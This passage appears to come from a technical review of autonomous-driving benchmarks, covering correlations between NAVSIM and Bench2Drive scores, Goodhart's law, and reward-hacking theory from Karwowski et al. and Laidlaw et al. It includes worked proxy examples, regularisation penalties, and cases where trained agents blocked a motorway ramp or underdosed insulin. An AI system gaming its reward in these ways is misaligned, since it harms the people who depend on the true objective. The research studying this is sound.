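Only eight methods had complete results on both benchmarks, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 is wide, from about 0.55 to 0.98 by a standard approximation. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive can also differ by about five points. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which leaves little variation to correlate, so the low figure for that term does not mean that collisions are unimportant.

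The planner SafeDrive ranked third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, although it had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which is penalized for slowness. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it in the ranking.

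### Why a correlated score can fail as a target

All these correlations describe existing planners. Training on a score changes the planners, so the correlation may no longer hold. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The available policies fill a region with flat sides, and every per-step reward increases steadily in one direction across it. Training on a proxy, a stand-in for the true objective, moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of the region. The policy can then move only along the edge, which may lead away from the true objective.

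A simplified example has two coordinates, progress p and safety s. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 3. The proxy is 2p + s and the true objective is p + 2s. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest until it reaches the boundary p + s = 3 at (2, 1), where the proxy is 5 and the true objective is 4. Continuing along the boundary to (3, 0) raises the proxy to 6 but lowers the true objective to 3.

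Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on imperfect proxies in a wide range of small artificial environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure does not estimate how often engineers' proxies fail.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, sin θ is 0.6 and the steepest gain is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. Along the edge the proxy gains only 0.71 per unit, so training stops at (2, 1), just before the true objective would start to fall.

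The rule prevented every such fall in their experiments, but it is pessimistic. On average, it reduced the reward by 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. In the example, it also misses the best policy, (0, 3), whose true value is 6.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They call it reward hacking when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Measuring gains over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

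true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·D))

where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is 0 if nothing has changed, 1 if the new policy does only half of what the base policy did, twice as often, and 9 if it does only a tenth, ten times as often.

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 when D = 1. When D = 9, the lower limit is −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen. A high correlation therefore protects against such a fall only while the planner behaves much like those used to measure the correlation.

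The formula suggests a remedy, which is to train on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on the traffic simulation in which agents learned to block a motorway ramp, and on a simulation of insulin dosing whose proxy puts too much weight on cost. The table gives median true rewards in thousands, and values closer to zero are better:

| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
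|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a standard (KL) penalty on changed actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on changed states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

The difference in the insulin column arises because slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time but add up to dangerous glucose levels. A penalty on changed actions misses this cumulative effect unless it also covers the states the policy reaches.

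Something similar may explain Qwen-Drive's results. Its training reward included a bonus for plans close to the human driver's path, but repeated replanning could still take the car into unfamiliar situations. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a planner that commits to one path per scene, because it cannot change which scenes it faces.

The table shows the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing the best one required the true reward. An engineer could instead calculate a strength from r, but that also requires knowing how good the driving is. The correlations between benchmarks cannot replace r because they compare whole planners instead of individual situations and actions.

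Both theories assume that the true objective is a sum of per-step rewards, so they fit NAVSIM, where each episode has one step, better than they fit CARLA's score for a long route.

### The case for a fixed public score

Before NAVSIM, many researchers tested planners on nuScenes. The dataset had no standard planning metric, so they wrote their own, and the results were inconsistent. About three-quarters of the scenes involved driving straight ahead, and a network that received no camera images could match the best published results.

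*NAVSIM* scored all the models the same way and found that such a "blind" network reached 65.6, against about 84 for models with cameras. It also found that TransFuser, which trains in a day on one graphics processor, did as well as PARA-Drive, which needs 80 processors for three days. NAVSIM always gives the same score to the same paths, so differences in score cannot come from randomness in the evaluation. The organisers of its 2024 competition kept the test annotations private, which stopped the 143 teams from tuning their entries to them.

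Outsiders can also find the faults in a published formula. Zimmerlin and colleagues needed little more than algebra to find the best place to stop, and CARLA replaced the formula about three months after their paper appeared. If a neural network had learned the same faulty score, its weights would have been much harder to inspect.

NAVSIM's developers likewise added driving direction to the extended PDM score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* rescored the same paths with the extended formula, and ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 4.2 points to 1.9. DiffusionDrive's gain shrank from 2.9 to 0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a version of TOAD that searched for paths with a high extended score, direction compliance rose slightly instead of falling.

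Adding terms to the score does not ensure that it measures good driving. ReCogDrive-2B's extended score still rose while its lane-keeping subscore fell from 86.0 to 80.2. Making the comfort term continuous did not change which version of DiffusionDrive ranked higher, because the new term still measured the car's motion after the controller had smoothed it. The paper therefore recommends retesting the whole scoring process after each change, including what happens when a planner trains on the new score.
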